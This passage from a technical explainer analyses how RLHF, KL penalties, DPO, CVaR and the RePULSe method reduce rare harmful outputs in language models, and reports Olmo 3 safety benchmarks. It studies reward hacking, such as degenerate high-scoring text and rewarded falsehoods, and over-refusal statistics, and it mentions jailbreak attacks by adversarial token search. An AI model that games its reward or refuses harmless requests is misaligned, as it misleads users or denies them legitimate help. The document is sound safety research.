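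Suppose the policy gives four answers to the question about bleach and ammonia. Three are sound warnings that score 1.2, and one is dangerous advice that scores −3.4. Subtracting the average of the other three scores from each answer's score gives −3.4 − 1.2 = −4.6 for the dangerous answer and 1.2 − (−0.33) = 1.53 for each warning. If all four had been warnings with the same score, every result would have been zero and the policy would have learned nothing from them, which is one reason progress on rare outputs is slow.

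Many developers use PPO, a more elaborate algorithm with an additional network that estimates how good an answer should be. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) calls this network the value function and notes that standard RLHF trains it alongside the policy.

If nothing holds the policy back, it drifts towards whatever scores highest. Zhao and colleagues warn of overoptimisation, degenerate text and a loss of variety, and a reward model may overvalue superficial features such as length, as Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*. Developers therefore often add a KL penalty. Write $\pi$ for the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model. For each sampled answer, the software subtracts from the score

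$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

If the policy has made an answer 20 times as likely as it was in the reference model, the charge is about $3\beta$. The average of the logarithm over the policy's answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models. It is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model. (Zhao and colleagues write the strength as 1/β, so in their paper a larger β means a weaker penalty.)

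### The ideal policy under the penalty

The penalised problem has an exact solution, which shows how far training could reduce a failure if it worked perfectly. For a single prompt, training tries to maximise

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\left[ r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right].$$

The score $r(x,y)$ equals $\beta \log e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, so it can move inside the logarithm:

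$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}.$$

The denominator is nearly a probability distribution, but its values don't add up to 1. Let $Z(x)$ be their sum over all answers, and divide by it to get

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The objective then becomes

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}.$$

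The first term does not depend on the policy. The sum in the second term is the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are the same. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, which multiplies each answer's old probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results so that they sum to 1.

This ideal policy never reduces an answer's probability to zero, because $e^{r/\beta}$ is positive for every finite score. A language model gives every token some probability, so the probability of every possible answer starts above zero and stays there. Software can discard the least likely tokens when it samples an answer, but this blocks only the bad answers that contain one of those tokens.

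For the assistant, suppose that all acceptable answers score alike and that bad answers score lower by a gap $\Delta$. The rescaling then affects good and bad answers equally, and only the odds change:

$$\frac{q_{\text{new}}}{1 - q_{\text{new}}} = \frac{q_{\text{old}}}{1 - q_{\text{old}}}\, e^{-\Delta/\beta}.$$

With a gap of 4.6 and β = 1, the multiplier is about 0.01. The probability of a bad output falls from one in 1,000 to about one in 100,000, so the assistant fails about 100 times a day instead of 10,000. At β = 0.5, the multiplier is about 0.0001, which leaves about one failure in ten million, or one a day.

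If the gap comes from people's choices, the formula has a simple reading. When 99% of people reject the bad answer, the odds of rejection are 99 to 1, and at β = 1 training divides the odds of failure by 99. The wrong dose of medicine, which only 70% rejected, gets a much smaller reduction:

| Strength of the penalty | Failures a day if 99% reject the bad answer | Failures a day if 70% reject it |
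|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| β = 2 | 1,000 | 6,500 |
| β = 1 | 100 | 4,300 |
| β = 0.5 | 1 | 1,800 |
| β = 0.25 | one in 26 years | 340 |

A weaker penalty can make some failures rarer, but it also magnifies the effect of every other difference in score, including the mistaken ones. A bad answer that the reward model scores the same as the good ones would not become rarer in the second or third column at any penalty strength.

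The objective also gives very little weight to removing these rare failures. At β = 1, reducing them from 10,000 a day to 100 raises $J$ by about 0.004. A policy with no failures would differ from the ideal one by only 0.00001 in $J$. The gap between a clear warning about bleach and a vague one was 0.8, so making all answers slightly clearer raises $J$ more than nearly eliminating this failure.

Real training only approaches the ideal policy, because the same weights produce every answer and developers stop the run after a limited number of steps. Some developers now omit the KL penalty. *Olmo 3* (2025), an account of how the Allen Institute for AI built a family of open models, reports that reinforcement learning without the penalty did not cause overoptimisation or instability. With β = 0, the ideal policy would put all its probability on the highest-scoring answers, so the length of the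 run and the size of each step determine how far the policy moves.

### Direct preference optimisation

The formula for the ideal policy also leads to direct preference optimisation, or DPO. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the steps. First, solve the formula for the score:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, and $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for both answers, so it cancels. If the policy takes the place of $\pi^*$, the loss for a comparison between the preferred answer $y_w$ and the rejected answer $y_l$ is

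$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right).$$

This is the reward model's loss from before, with a ratio of probabilities in place of each score. Suppose that training has made the clear warning about bleach 1.5 times as likely as it was in the reference model, and the vague warning half as likely. The ratio of the clear warning's probability to the vague one's has tripled, so at β = 1 the policy implies that three people in four prefer the clear warning. If more than three in four do, further training increases the ratio.

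The software takes a recorded pair of answers, computes each answer's probability under the policy and the reference model, and adjusts the policy's weights without having to sample an answer. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, reports that it matched or beat RLHF methods, including those based on PPO, with almost no tuning.

The same loss has two weaknesses as a way of removing bad outputs. First, it depends only on the ratio, so the policy can lower it by making both answers less likely. If the clear warning becomes half as likely and the vague one a sixth as likely, the ratio has again tripled. The lost probability goes to answers that no labeller compared, some of which may be worse. Second, if everybody prefers the same answer, a larger ratio always lowers the loss. The developers then have to decide when to stop training, because the penalty doesn't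 stop the ratio from growing.

The 2023 paper left open how DPO would behave on unfamiliar inputs and what overoptimisation would look like without a separate reward model. The Olmo team partly answered the second question when it found that scores on different tasks peaked after different amounts of preference training and then fell. The team therefore tuned the size of the dataset.

### Costs of training

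Most of the computation in reinforcement learning goes into generating answers. For its 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, the Olmo team used 56 graphics processors to generate answers and 16 to update the weights. The original run took about 15 days, which a later version of the software cut to six. The DPO stage for that model used 32 processors for one pass over 150,000 pairs. The difference between the two methods is probably smaller for an ordinary assistant, because these reasoning models' answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens.

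DPO is therefore the natural choice for a team with a good set of comparisons and a limited budget. Reinforcement learning makes more sense when the policy's current answers differ from those in the comparisons, because it scores new answers from the policy during training. Reinforcement learning can also combine a preference score with other rewards, such as whether code passes its tests.

Developers can use both DPO and reinforcement learning. On a set of mostly maths, coding and reasoning tests, *Olmo 3* reports an average score of 70.1 before either method, 72.7 after DPO, 71.9 after reinforcement learning alone and 74.1 after both. These scores come from single evaluation runs, so the smaller differences may be noise.

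### Measured reductions, stage by stage

The reward model may not explain all of InstructGPT's drop in toxic outputs, because the language model also learned from labellers' demonstrations. Anthropic's 2022 study gives better evidence about the effect of training on preferences, because adding harmlessness comparisons to the helpfulness comparisons made its assistant significantly more harmless.

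Open recipes now make it possible to test a model after each stage. Olmo 3 comes in an Instruct version, which answers directly, and a Think version, which writes out its reasoning first. Both go through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example answers, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. *Olmo 3* gives these safety scores, where higher is better:

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
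|---|---|---|---|
| Think, 7 billion parameters | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |
| Think, 32 billion | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8, then 83.6 after a longer run |
| Instruct, 7 billion | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 |
| Instruct, 32 billion | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

Each score averages six tests, most of which use harmful requests or jailbreaks. The Think models improved at every stage, while both Instruct models finished below their SFT scores. DPO changed the average by about two points or less in three models and lowered it by three points in the fourth.

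The table has no score for the model before SFT. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, supply that starting point for the 7-billion-parameter models. They put two sets of harmful prompts to each released version, 440 from SORRY-Bench and 1,200 from AILuminate, took one answer to each, and had a Claude model judge whether the final answer gave harmful help. The percentage of unsafe answers was as follows:

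| Version | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Before any of the three stages | 39.0 | 35.4 |
| Instruct after SFT | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Instruct after all stages | 3.9 | 9.8 |
| Think after SFT | 8.9 | 13.8 |
| Think after all stages | 7.6 | 15.3 |

Nearly all the improvement had happened by the end of SFT. On SORRY-Bench, the Instruct model's later rise amounts to about four prompts and could easily be chance. On AILuminate, its unsafe answers rose from about 58 to about 118, an increase too large to be explained by chance in sampling.

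Latif and colleagues found that DPO raised the unsafe rate in both versions, whereas the Olmo team's average safety score rose slightly after DPO for both. The two sets of tests use different prompts and judges, and the Olmo average combines gains on some tests with losses on others. After DPO, the small Instruct model's score rose from 87.7 to 94.3 on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, but fell from 90.0 to 82.9 on a family of jailbreaks called "Do Anything Now". Whether a training stage reduces or increases bad outputs can depend on which ones are tested.

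### Which part of the training caused the reduction

A drop in failures between two stages shows that something in the later stage helped, but each stage changes several things at once. In the SFT data for the smaller Think model, about 90,000 of the 2.27 million examples came from safety datasets, which include refusals for the model to copy. The team also removed some chat examples tagged "unsafe". The safety examples and the filtering could explain the large early drop in failures without any preference training.

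Preference training may still have contributed indirectly. DeepSeek R1 generated the answers to the safety prompts in that SFT dataset. If DeepSeek had used preferences to teach R1 when to refuse, Olmo would have learned that behavior by imitating R1's answers. Comparing Olmo's training stages would then attribute to SFT an effect that came from DeepSeek's reward model.

The DPO stage doesn't isolate human preferences either. In many of Olmo's pairs, the preferred answer came from a large model, Qwen3 32B, and the rejected one from a version with 0.6 billion parameters. In others, a GPT-4.1 judge chose the preferred answer. The Qwen pairs may explain why the larger Instruct model became less safe. Its safety score before DPO was 92.1, while Qwen3 32B scored 81.6 on the same tests. Training it to write more like a model with a lower safety score could well lower its own, although the team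 did not test this explanation.

The order of the stages also affects how much each one appears to contribute. The small Instruct model gave unsafe answers to only 3% of the SORRY-Bench prompts before DPO began, so DPO could have lowered that rate by at most three percentage points. DPO might have accounted for most of the reduction if the team had run it first. The team also trained several candidates at each stage and chose among them by benchmark scores and informal tests, so part of the difference between stages may come from selection.

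Training can change a model's safety a great deal even when it includes no safety data. Latif and colleagues tested Olmo models trained by reinforcement learning on one kind of task, starting directly from the base model. The unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench fell from 39.0% to 10.3% after training on precise instructions, but rose to 55.7% after training on general chat. A model trained to satisfy formatting rules may write answers that are useless to a criminal, and a judge would count those as safe. Neither change is much evidence about the value of preferences.

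A fair test would start from one model and train copies on the same prompts, with and without the preferences. *Olmo 3* reports a similar experiment. Imitating only the preferred answers lowered the model's average score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on pairs containing those answers raised it to 72.9. The contrast between good and bad answers clearly mattered. But the tests covered knowledge, reasoning, maths, code and instruction following, so they don't show whether the contrast also made harmful answers rarer.

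Latif and colleagues used a different kind of reward. They had Claude Opus 4.8 grade answers from VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, for harm and helpfulness. They then trained copies of the model in different ways and sampled eight answers to each of 200 harmful prompts. Counting the visible reasoning, 15.4% of the original model's responses were unsafe. The copy trained by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty earned the highest reward during training, but its unsafe rate was almost the same, at 15.2%. The training prompts included a safety instruction that the test prompts lacked, so the model may have learned to refuse mainly when told to.

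Another method reduced the rate to 9.9%. At each step, it made 30 slightly altered copies of the model, graded their answers, and moved the weights towards those of the better copies. It also pulled the weights back towards their starting values, much as a KL penalty pulls the policy back towards the reference model. Without that pull, the rate fell only to 13.8%. Both versions started from the same model and used the same prompts and reward, so the difference is good evidence that holding a model close to its starting point can improve safety as well as limit it. However, each version was trained only once, the same Claude model graded answers in both training and testing, and the researchers had also used the test prompts to check earlier versions.

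Anthropic's comparison suggests that preference training can help reduce harm, and the formula explains why it should when bad answers score lower. But the Olmo results suggest that, in a modern recipe, supervised examples can remove most of the common failures before preference training begins. So if the finished assistant is safer than the original, its developers can't assume that the reward model caused the improvement.

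### Needless refusals

A policy can avoid harmful answers by refusing everything, so safety training can also make it refuse harmless requests. Suppose an assistant initially refuses 1% of requests to explain how to "kill" a frozen computer program, and the reward model mistakenly scores the refusal 3 points above a helpful reply. The formula for the ideal policy then gives a refusal rate of 17% at β = 1 and 80% at β = 0.5, the setting that cut dangerous advice to one case a day.

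WildJailbreak tests both sides of this. It has 2,000 harmful requests dressed up to get past a model's defences and 250 harmless ones with similar wording. These are the results in *Olmo 3*, in per cent, with another open model, K2-V2, for comparison:

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Instruct 32B after SFT | 83.5 | 86.9 |
| Instruct 32B after DPO | 51.5 | 99.6 |
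| Instruct 32B after reinforcement learning | 60.5 | 98.8 |
| Think 32B after DPO | 17.5 | 99.6 |
| Think 32B after 750 steps of reinforcement learning | 25.6 | 99.7 |
| Think 32B after 2,300 steps | 71.7 | 92.3 |
| K2-V2 70B | 99.6 | 5.7 |

DPO made the Instruct model much more willing to answer both harmful and harmless requests. Its safety score fell, but it also stopped refusing about one in eight harmless requests. By contrast, longer reinforcement learning made the Think model refuse far more attacks, and its needless refusals rose from about one to about 19 of the 250 harmless requests. The training prompts had no separate safety category, so this change may be a side effect of training the model to score well with a general-purpose judge.

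K2-V2 refused 94% of the harmless requests in WildJailbreak and still had an overall safety score of 88.5, higher than the Think model's 83.6. Only two of the six tests in the average penalise needless refusals, and WildJailbreak does so for only half of its score, so these refusals lowered K2-V2's average by only about eight points. On XSTest, which uses ordinary wording and mixes unsafe prompts with safe ones that sound unsafe, K2-V2 scored 87.9, so it refused at most about a fifth of the safe ones. Its needless refusals seem to be concentrated in requests that look like jailbreaks.

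Such requests are a small part of normal traffic, but nearly all traffic is harmless. If training removed all of the assistant's 10,000 daily failures but made it refuse one harmless request in a hundred, it would wrongly refuse about 100,000 people a day. That might be worthwhile if the failures were instructions that could kill somebody, but not if they were mild flattery. Scores from a reward model trained on a single overall preference can't be used to make this judgement, because they leave out severity.

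## Bad outputs that training no longer samples

Even if the reward model scores every bad answer well below every good one, the trained policy can still produce bad answers. Reinforcement learning trains the policy on its own answers, so as the policy improves, it produces fewer bad answers to learn from.

### What one sampled answer changes

After the software draws an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, REINFORCE changes the policy's weights $\theta$ as follows:

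$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\big(r(x,y) - b\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $b$ is the baseline, such as the average score of the other answers. Moving the weights along the gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ makes $y$ more likely.

Only the sampled answer appears in this formula. Zhao and colleagues point out that a bad answer the policy never samples can therefore become less likely only indirectly. Either other answers gain probability, which leaves less for the bad one, or the policy generalises from a similar answer that it did sample.

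A rare output may never come up. If the policy gives a bad output once in a million answers, the chance that a million training samples all miss it is

$$\left(1 - 10^{-6}\right)^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx e^{-1} \approx 0.37.$$

Developers would need about three million samples for a 95% chance of seeing the bad output at least once. After deployment, the hypothetical assistant would produce it about ten times a day.

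### Why each further reduction takes longer

Training also slows down on bad outputs that it does sample. The simplest case has one prompt and two possible answers, with the good answer scoring $\Delta$ points more than the bad one. The policy has one adjustable number, the gap $g$ between the two answers' logits, which are the raw values that the network converts into probabilities. The probability of the bad answer is

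$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{g}}.$$

Suppose there is no KL penalty and training uses exact gradients, which average over all possible samples and so remove the effect of luck. The expected score is the good answer's score minus $\Delta p$. Widening the gap lowers $p$ at the rate $p(1-p)$, so gradient ascent widens it at the rate

$$\frac{dg}{dt} = \eta \Delta\, p(1-p).$$

Multiplying by $-p(1-p)$ gives the rate at which the probability changes:

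$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta \Delta\, p^2 (1-p)^2 \approx -\eta \Delta\, p^2 \quad \text{when } p \text{ is small.}$$

One factor of $p$ is there because the policy seldom draws the bad answer. The other is there because widening the gap by a given amount removes a fixed fraction of $p$, which is a small amount when $p$ is small. The solution is

$$\frac{1}{p(t)} \approx \frac{1}{p(0)} + \eta \Delta\, t,$$

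so $p$ eventually shrinks like one over the training time. From even odds, it takes about $1{,}000/(\eta\Delta)$ units of time to reach one in a thousand and about $1{,}000{,}000/(\eta\Delta)$ to reach one in a million, which is a thousand times as long.

To put this in terms of samples, let $t$ count the answers drawn, and suppose that each draw of the bad answer widens the gap by 0.023. The assistant starts at one failure in a thousand, and its progress on average would look like this:

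| Failures a day | Training samples needed | Bad answers among them |
|---|---|---|
| From 10,000 to 1,000 | 390,000 | 100 |
| From 1,000 to 100 | 3.9 million | 100 |
| From 100 to 10 | 39 million | 100 |

Each tenfold reduction in the rate of bad answers requires finding about 100 of them, which takes ten times as many samples as the previous reduction did. If the baseline is the policy's average score, good answers supply only a fraction $p$ of the total update, or 0.1% at the assistant's starting point.

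The slowdown also occurs with more than two answers. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) proved that with exact gradients, the shortfall in expected reward shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of training steps, and that no faster rate is possible in general. The proof covers policies with a separate adjustable number for every choice, whereas a language model shares its weights among all its answers.

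Mei and colleagues also showed that adding an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its choices varied, makes convergence exponentially fast. The bonus acts like a KL penalty towards a reference model that makes every answer equally likely. But the policy it converges to still sometimes gives bad answers, as does the ideal policy under a KL penalty. In the two-answer case, a KL penalty only weakens the push against the bad answer, so the policy takes longer to reach any given failure rate.

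*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that reward rises slowly when a reward model gives the policy's answers similar scores, even if the reward model is accurate. If one answer in a million is bad and its score differs from the others by 4.6 points, the standard deviation of the scores is only 0.0046.

Prompts whose answers receive more varied scores dominate training. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proves that the expected gradient for a prompt nearly vanishes when the scores of its answers vary little, including with PPO. Adam, the usual optimiser, rescales the update for the whole batch together, so a prompt on which nearly every answer is good still contributes almost nothing compared with the others.

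### Whether corrections spread to unsampled answers

The two-answer model leaves out generalisation. In a real network, an update on one answer also changes the probabilities of others. For a small step on answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the effect on another answer $y'$ to prompt $x'$ is approximately

$$\text{change in } \log \pi(y' \mid x') \approx \eta\,\big(r(x,y) - b\big)\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y' \mid x') \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y \mid x).$$

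The dot product measures how much the two answers depend on the same weights in the same way. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses a more detailed version of this formula to study how training on one prompt affects the first token of the answer to another.

If the overlap is large and positive, lowering the probability of one bad answer also lowers the probability of the other. A policy that learns not to explain how to make a poison will probably refuse a paraphrase of the same request. If the overlap is zero, the other answer's probability doesn't change. A bad answer can become more likely if it overlaps with good answers that training rewards. For example, training could make a medical answer with the wrong dose more likely, because it resembles a good answer in almost every other respect.

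Some generalisation must occur, since developers train on a tiny share of users' requests. Zhao and colleagues found a hint of it in a preliminary test. An extra penalty on a wider range of low-scoring outputs reduced outputs below a strict threshold more than an extra penalty on those outputs alone. They suspect that the policy generalised from the milder failures to the worse ones.

But generalisation doesn't remove every failure, and it can make some more common. Training Olmo on precise instructions made it safer, while training it on general chat made it less safe, although neither run targeted safety. Angell and colleagues credit alignment with greatly reducing harmful outputs, yet they still found some in every model they sampled heavily. This suggests the one-over-time formula overestimates the rate of failures that resemble common ones and may be about right for isolated ones.

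Bad answers can also lose probability because probabilities must sum to one. When an update lowers the logit of one unlikely token, it raises every other token's logit in proportion to that other token's current probability, so the most likely token gains the most. Rescaling the probabilities then leaves most of the other tokens less likely than before. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect, and *SPS* (2026) extends the analysis to whole answers. The effect makes other rare bad answers less likely, but also unusual good ones. Developers who penalize rare failures heavily may therefore end up with a policy that gives everyone much the same answer.

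### Making each bad answer count for more

The simplest remedy is to penalise low scores more heavily. For example, developers can replace the score $r$ with

$$r - c\,e^{-kr},$$

where $c$ and $k$ are positive constants. High scores hardly change, while low ones fall steeply. With both constants set to 1, a sound warning about bleach falls from 1.2 to 0.9, and dangerous advice falls from −3.4 to −33.4. The gap grows from 4.6 to 34.3, so the bad answer becomes less likely about seven times as fast. It still declines like one over time, however, and Zhao and colleagues observe that such changes usually lower average performance.

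Another remedy is to optimise the average of the worst few per cent of answers, known as the conditional value at risk, or CVaR. For a chosen fraction $\alpha$, let $q_\alpha$ be the score below which a fraction $\alpha$ of answers fall. Then

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r \mid r \le q_\alpha\,\big].$$

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* that if developers limit only the average harm, very safe answers can compensate for a few terrible ones. CVaR prevents most of this. Suppose one answer in a thousand scores 4.6 points below the rest. These bad answers lower the overall average by only 0.0046, but they make up a tenth of the worst 1% and lower that group's average by 0.46. In the two-answer model, using the average of the worst 1% makes training 100 times faster once $p$ is below 1%.

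Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, tried this on GPT-2 and GPT-J, two older language models. They began by training on every answer in each batch, so that the policy could learn from successes, and then gradually narrowed training to the lowest-scoring ones. In one task the model continued film reviews and earned reward for positive sentiment. In two others it continued online text and earned reward for avoiding toxicity. These are GPT-2's average scores on the hardest prompts, where higher is better:

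| Task | After supervised fine-tuning | After ordinary RLHF | After risk-averse RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | −2.47 | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Jigsaw comments | 0.53 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 1.15 | 2.56 | 2.83 |

The gain on film reviews is uncertain because each method had only three training runs, and the results varied a good deal between them. The risk-averse model also became slightly worse at predicting ordinary English on that task. The toxicity gains are more consistent. The hardest prompts were hostile or toxic openings that invited a similar continuation. The experiment therefore shows that the method helps on difficult prompts, but it doesn't show whether the method removes a one-in-a-million bad answer to an ordinary prompt.

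The right fraction $\alpha$ depends on the application. A medical assistant might need a small one, while a creative-writing tool would have more freedom with a large one. Liu and colleagues trained one policy across a range of fractions so that users could choose one later without retraining. Setting the fraction through the model's parameters gave more reliable control than writing it in the prompt. They tested the method on models with up to 8 billion parameters. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) instead constrains the whole distribution of harm scores, with adjustable weight on the worst part. It reports fewer safety violations than with a limit on average harm, and similar helpfulness.

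At the extreme, worst-case training optimises only the worst outcome. In *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) contrast such objectives with their own, which trains a model so that failures in a small test predict those in deployment. They note that a model's failures can be predictable without being rare.

CVaR training of this kind still depends on the policy to produce the bad answers. Developers need about 100 samples per prompt to see one answer from the worst 1%, and they then discard most of those samples. If none of the 100 is bad, the update only improves the weakest good answer.

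### Searching for bad answers with RePULSe

Developers can search for bad outputs and then train against them. Red-teaming looks for prompts that provoke failures, but the answers usually still come from the policy. RePULSe ("Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Low-reward Sequences"), a method from Zhao and colleagues, keeps the prompt fixed and searches for bad answers to it.

RePULSe trains a second language model, the sampler, alongside the policy. The sampler tries to draw answers from the distribution

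$$\rho(y \mid x) \propto \pi(y \mid x)\, e^{-k\,r(x,y)}.$$

This resembles the formula for the ideal policy with the sign of the score reversed, so low-scoring answers gain probability. The factor $\pi(y \mid x)$ directs the search towards bad answers that the current policy might give. Suppose a bad answer has a probability of one in a million and scores 4.6 points below the others. With $k = 3$, its odds are multiplied by $e^{13.8}$, or about 985,000, so a perfect sampler would produce it about half the time.

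No practical method samples exactly from this distribution. Zhao and colleagues train the sampler with a loss that becomes large when it misses bad answers in the distribution, to help it find many kinds of failure. They then reweight its answers to correct for the remaining mismatch.

The policy learns from both sources. Its average update is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[(r(x,y) - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y \mid x)\big] \;-\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \rho}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y \mid x)\big].$$

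The first term is ordinary REINFORCE. The second makes the sampler's answers less likely, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. An earlier version applied REINFORCE to the sampler's answers too, with their own average score as the baseline. It failed badly because nearly all the answers were bad, so the less bad ones scored above the average and became more likely.

The second term can remove the slowdown in the two-answer model. If a perfect sampler produces the bad answer half the time, the gap widens at a steady rate and $p$ falls exponentially, so each tenfold reduction takes about the same time. With $k = 3$ and a gap of 4.6, $p$ keeps falling this way until it is around one in a million. Below that, the sampler also produces fewer bad answers, and the slowdown returns.

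### The two-token experiment

Zhao and colleagues first tested RePULSe on a problem small enough to solve exactly. They trained DistilGPT2, a small language model, on the single prompt "This man is a" and allowed it two tokens of output. A toxicity classifier supplied the reward. An output counted as bad if it contained any token from a hand-picked list, mostly swear words.

Because each output was only two tokens long, the researchers could calculate the total probability of a bad output instead of estimating it from samples. They added up the probability that the first token was on the list. Then, for each acceptable first token, they added the probability that the second was on the list. This took about 50,000 evaluations of the network.

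REINFORCE and PPO quickly reduced the probability of bad outputs, but then made little further progress. RePULSe kept reducing it and reached a much lower level, while all the methods earned nearly the same average reward. Zhao and colleagues predicted this pattern, and it is fairly strong evidence that the slowdown can occur in a real network despite generalisation. The bad outputs were very similar to one another, which should have made generalisation easy. But the experiment used only one prompt and one small model.

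The trained policy gave outputs such as "member member", which the classifier scored highly but nobody would want. A strong KL penalty restored sensible answers such as "college professor". With that penalty in place, RePULSe was still less likely to produce bad outputs than a version of REINFORCE with a heavier penalty on low scores, at a similar average return (the reward minus the KL penalty).

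### The larger experiments

Two further experiments used complete but short answers. Both used a KL penalty and 20,000 training prompts, a mix of harmful and ordinary requests.

| | Smaller experiment | Larger experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | SmolLM, 135 million parameters | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters |
| Longest answer | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Score that counted as bad | Below −5 | Below −7 |
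| Usual range of scores | −7 to 7 | −10 to 10 |
| Test answers per trained model | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Training runs per setting | 10 | 5 |

On prompts outside the training set, RePULSe gave a better trade-off between average return and bad outputs than the alternatives, including PPO, REINFORCE and a heavier penalty on low scores. With the smaller model, the advantage appeared only at low rates of bad output. RePULSe also beat a version that looked for bad answers among the policy's own samples, so the learned sampler contributed to the improvement.

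The failures in these experiments were far more common than one in a million. Zhao and colleagues also compared the average return on the worst 0.01% of answers from the smaller model and the worst 0.3% from the larger one. They chose these fractions so the scores would be similar to those of the bad outputs, which suggests that bad outputs occurred at roughly those rates.

The experiments used the same reward model to provide the training reward and to identify bad outputs. This would be harmless if the reward model were always right, as assumed here. If it is sometimes wrong, the experiments show only that low scores became rarer, because a bad answer with a high score would count as a success. The researchers read examples before setting the score thresholds and judged most answers below the thresholds to be egregiously bad, but they accepted that they would miss other bad answers. The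 two-token experiment avoids this problem because it used a separate list to define bad outputs.

RePULSe also appeared to lower the success rate of attacks on the models, though the test used only ten prompts. Zhao and colleagues used a program to search for ten tokens that would make the policy comply when added to a harmful prompt. They counted an attack as successful if any of 1,000 answers scored below the threshold.

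### What the extra search costs

RePULSe needs answers from the sampler as well as the usual ones from the policy, which roughly doubles the computation. To make the comparison fair, Zhao and colleagues gave every method the same total number of samples, so RePULSe updated the policy half as often. Its advantage was larger when every method made the same number of updates.

The extra search is worthwhile mainly when ordinary training can do little more. The experiments used fairly strong KL penalties so that training would nearly converge with limited computation. With weaker penalties, RePULSe could beat other methods given the same number of passes over the prompts, but it fell far behind methods given twice as many. For the assistant, doubling the computation would be far more efficient than drawing 39 million samples to go from 100 failures a day to ten. Developers still at 10,000 failures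 a day would probably do better to run ordinary training for longer first.

The sampler itself is also dangerous because it learns to give harmful answers. Zhao and colleagues warn that a capable sampler could do significant damage if somebody stole or leaked it.

It isn't clear that the method would work on an assistant that is already fairly safe, because the policy in these experiments was small and started with plenty of bad outputs. If the sampler starts as a copy of a policy that fails once in a million answers, it will need about a million draws to find its first failure. It can find one sooner if slightly bad answers lead towards worse ones, because the factor $e^{-kr}$ favours each step down in score. Zhao and colleagues suspect that this is why their formula worked better than a strict cut-off, which gives the sampler no training signal until it finds a bad answer. But there may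 be no slightly bad answers that lead towards a wrong dose in an otherwise excellent answer, so the sampler would have to find that error by chance.

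## Bad outputs that the reward model scores too high

RePULSe searches for answers with low scores, so it misses bad answers that score well. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes such answers more common.

### How training spreads an overrated answer

Suppose an assistant has ten million conversations a day and, before training against the reward model, produces a certain kind of confident, well-written falsehood in one of them. Suppose the reward model scores these falsehoods 2 points above ordinary good answers. Under a KL penalty with coefficient β, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of these falsehoods relative to ordinary good answers by $e^{2/\beta}$. At β = 0.5 this is $e^4$, or about 55, so the assistant now gives the falsehood about 55 times a day.

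The same training also removes failures that the reward model scores correctly. If those begin at 10,000 a day and score 4.6 points below good answers, the two effects combine as follows:

| Strength of the penalty | Correctly scored failures a day | Overrated failures a day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10,000 | 1 | 10,001 |
| β = 1 | 100 | 7 | 108 |
| β = 0.66 | 9 | 21 | 30 |
| β = 0.5 | 1 | 55 | 56 |
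| β = 0.25 | almost none | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| β = 0.1 | almost none | 9.8 million | 9.8 million |

The total is lowest near β = 0.66. A weaker penalty makes the assistant worse, and at β = 0.1 it answers 98% of the time with a falsehood that hardly any tester would have found.

Real training takes time to get there, because it first has to sample the falsehood. A run of a million samples has only about a 10% chance of drawing it even once. In the two-answer model with no KL penalty, a bad answer that scores higher than the good one grows as

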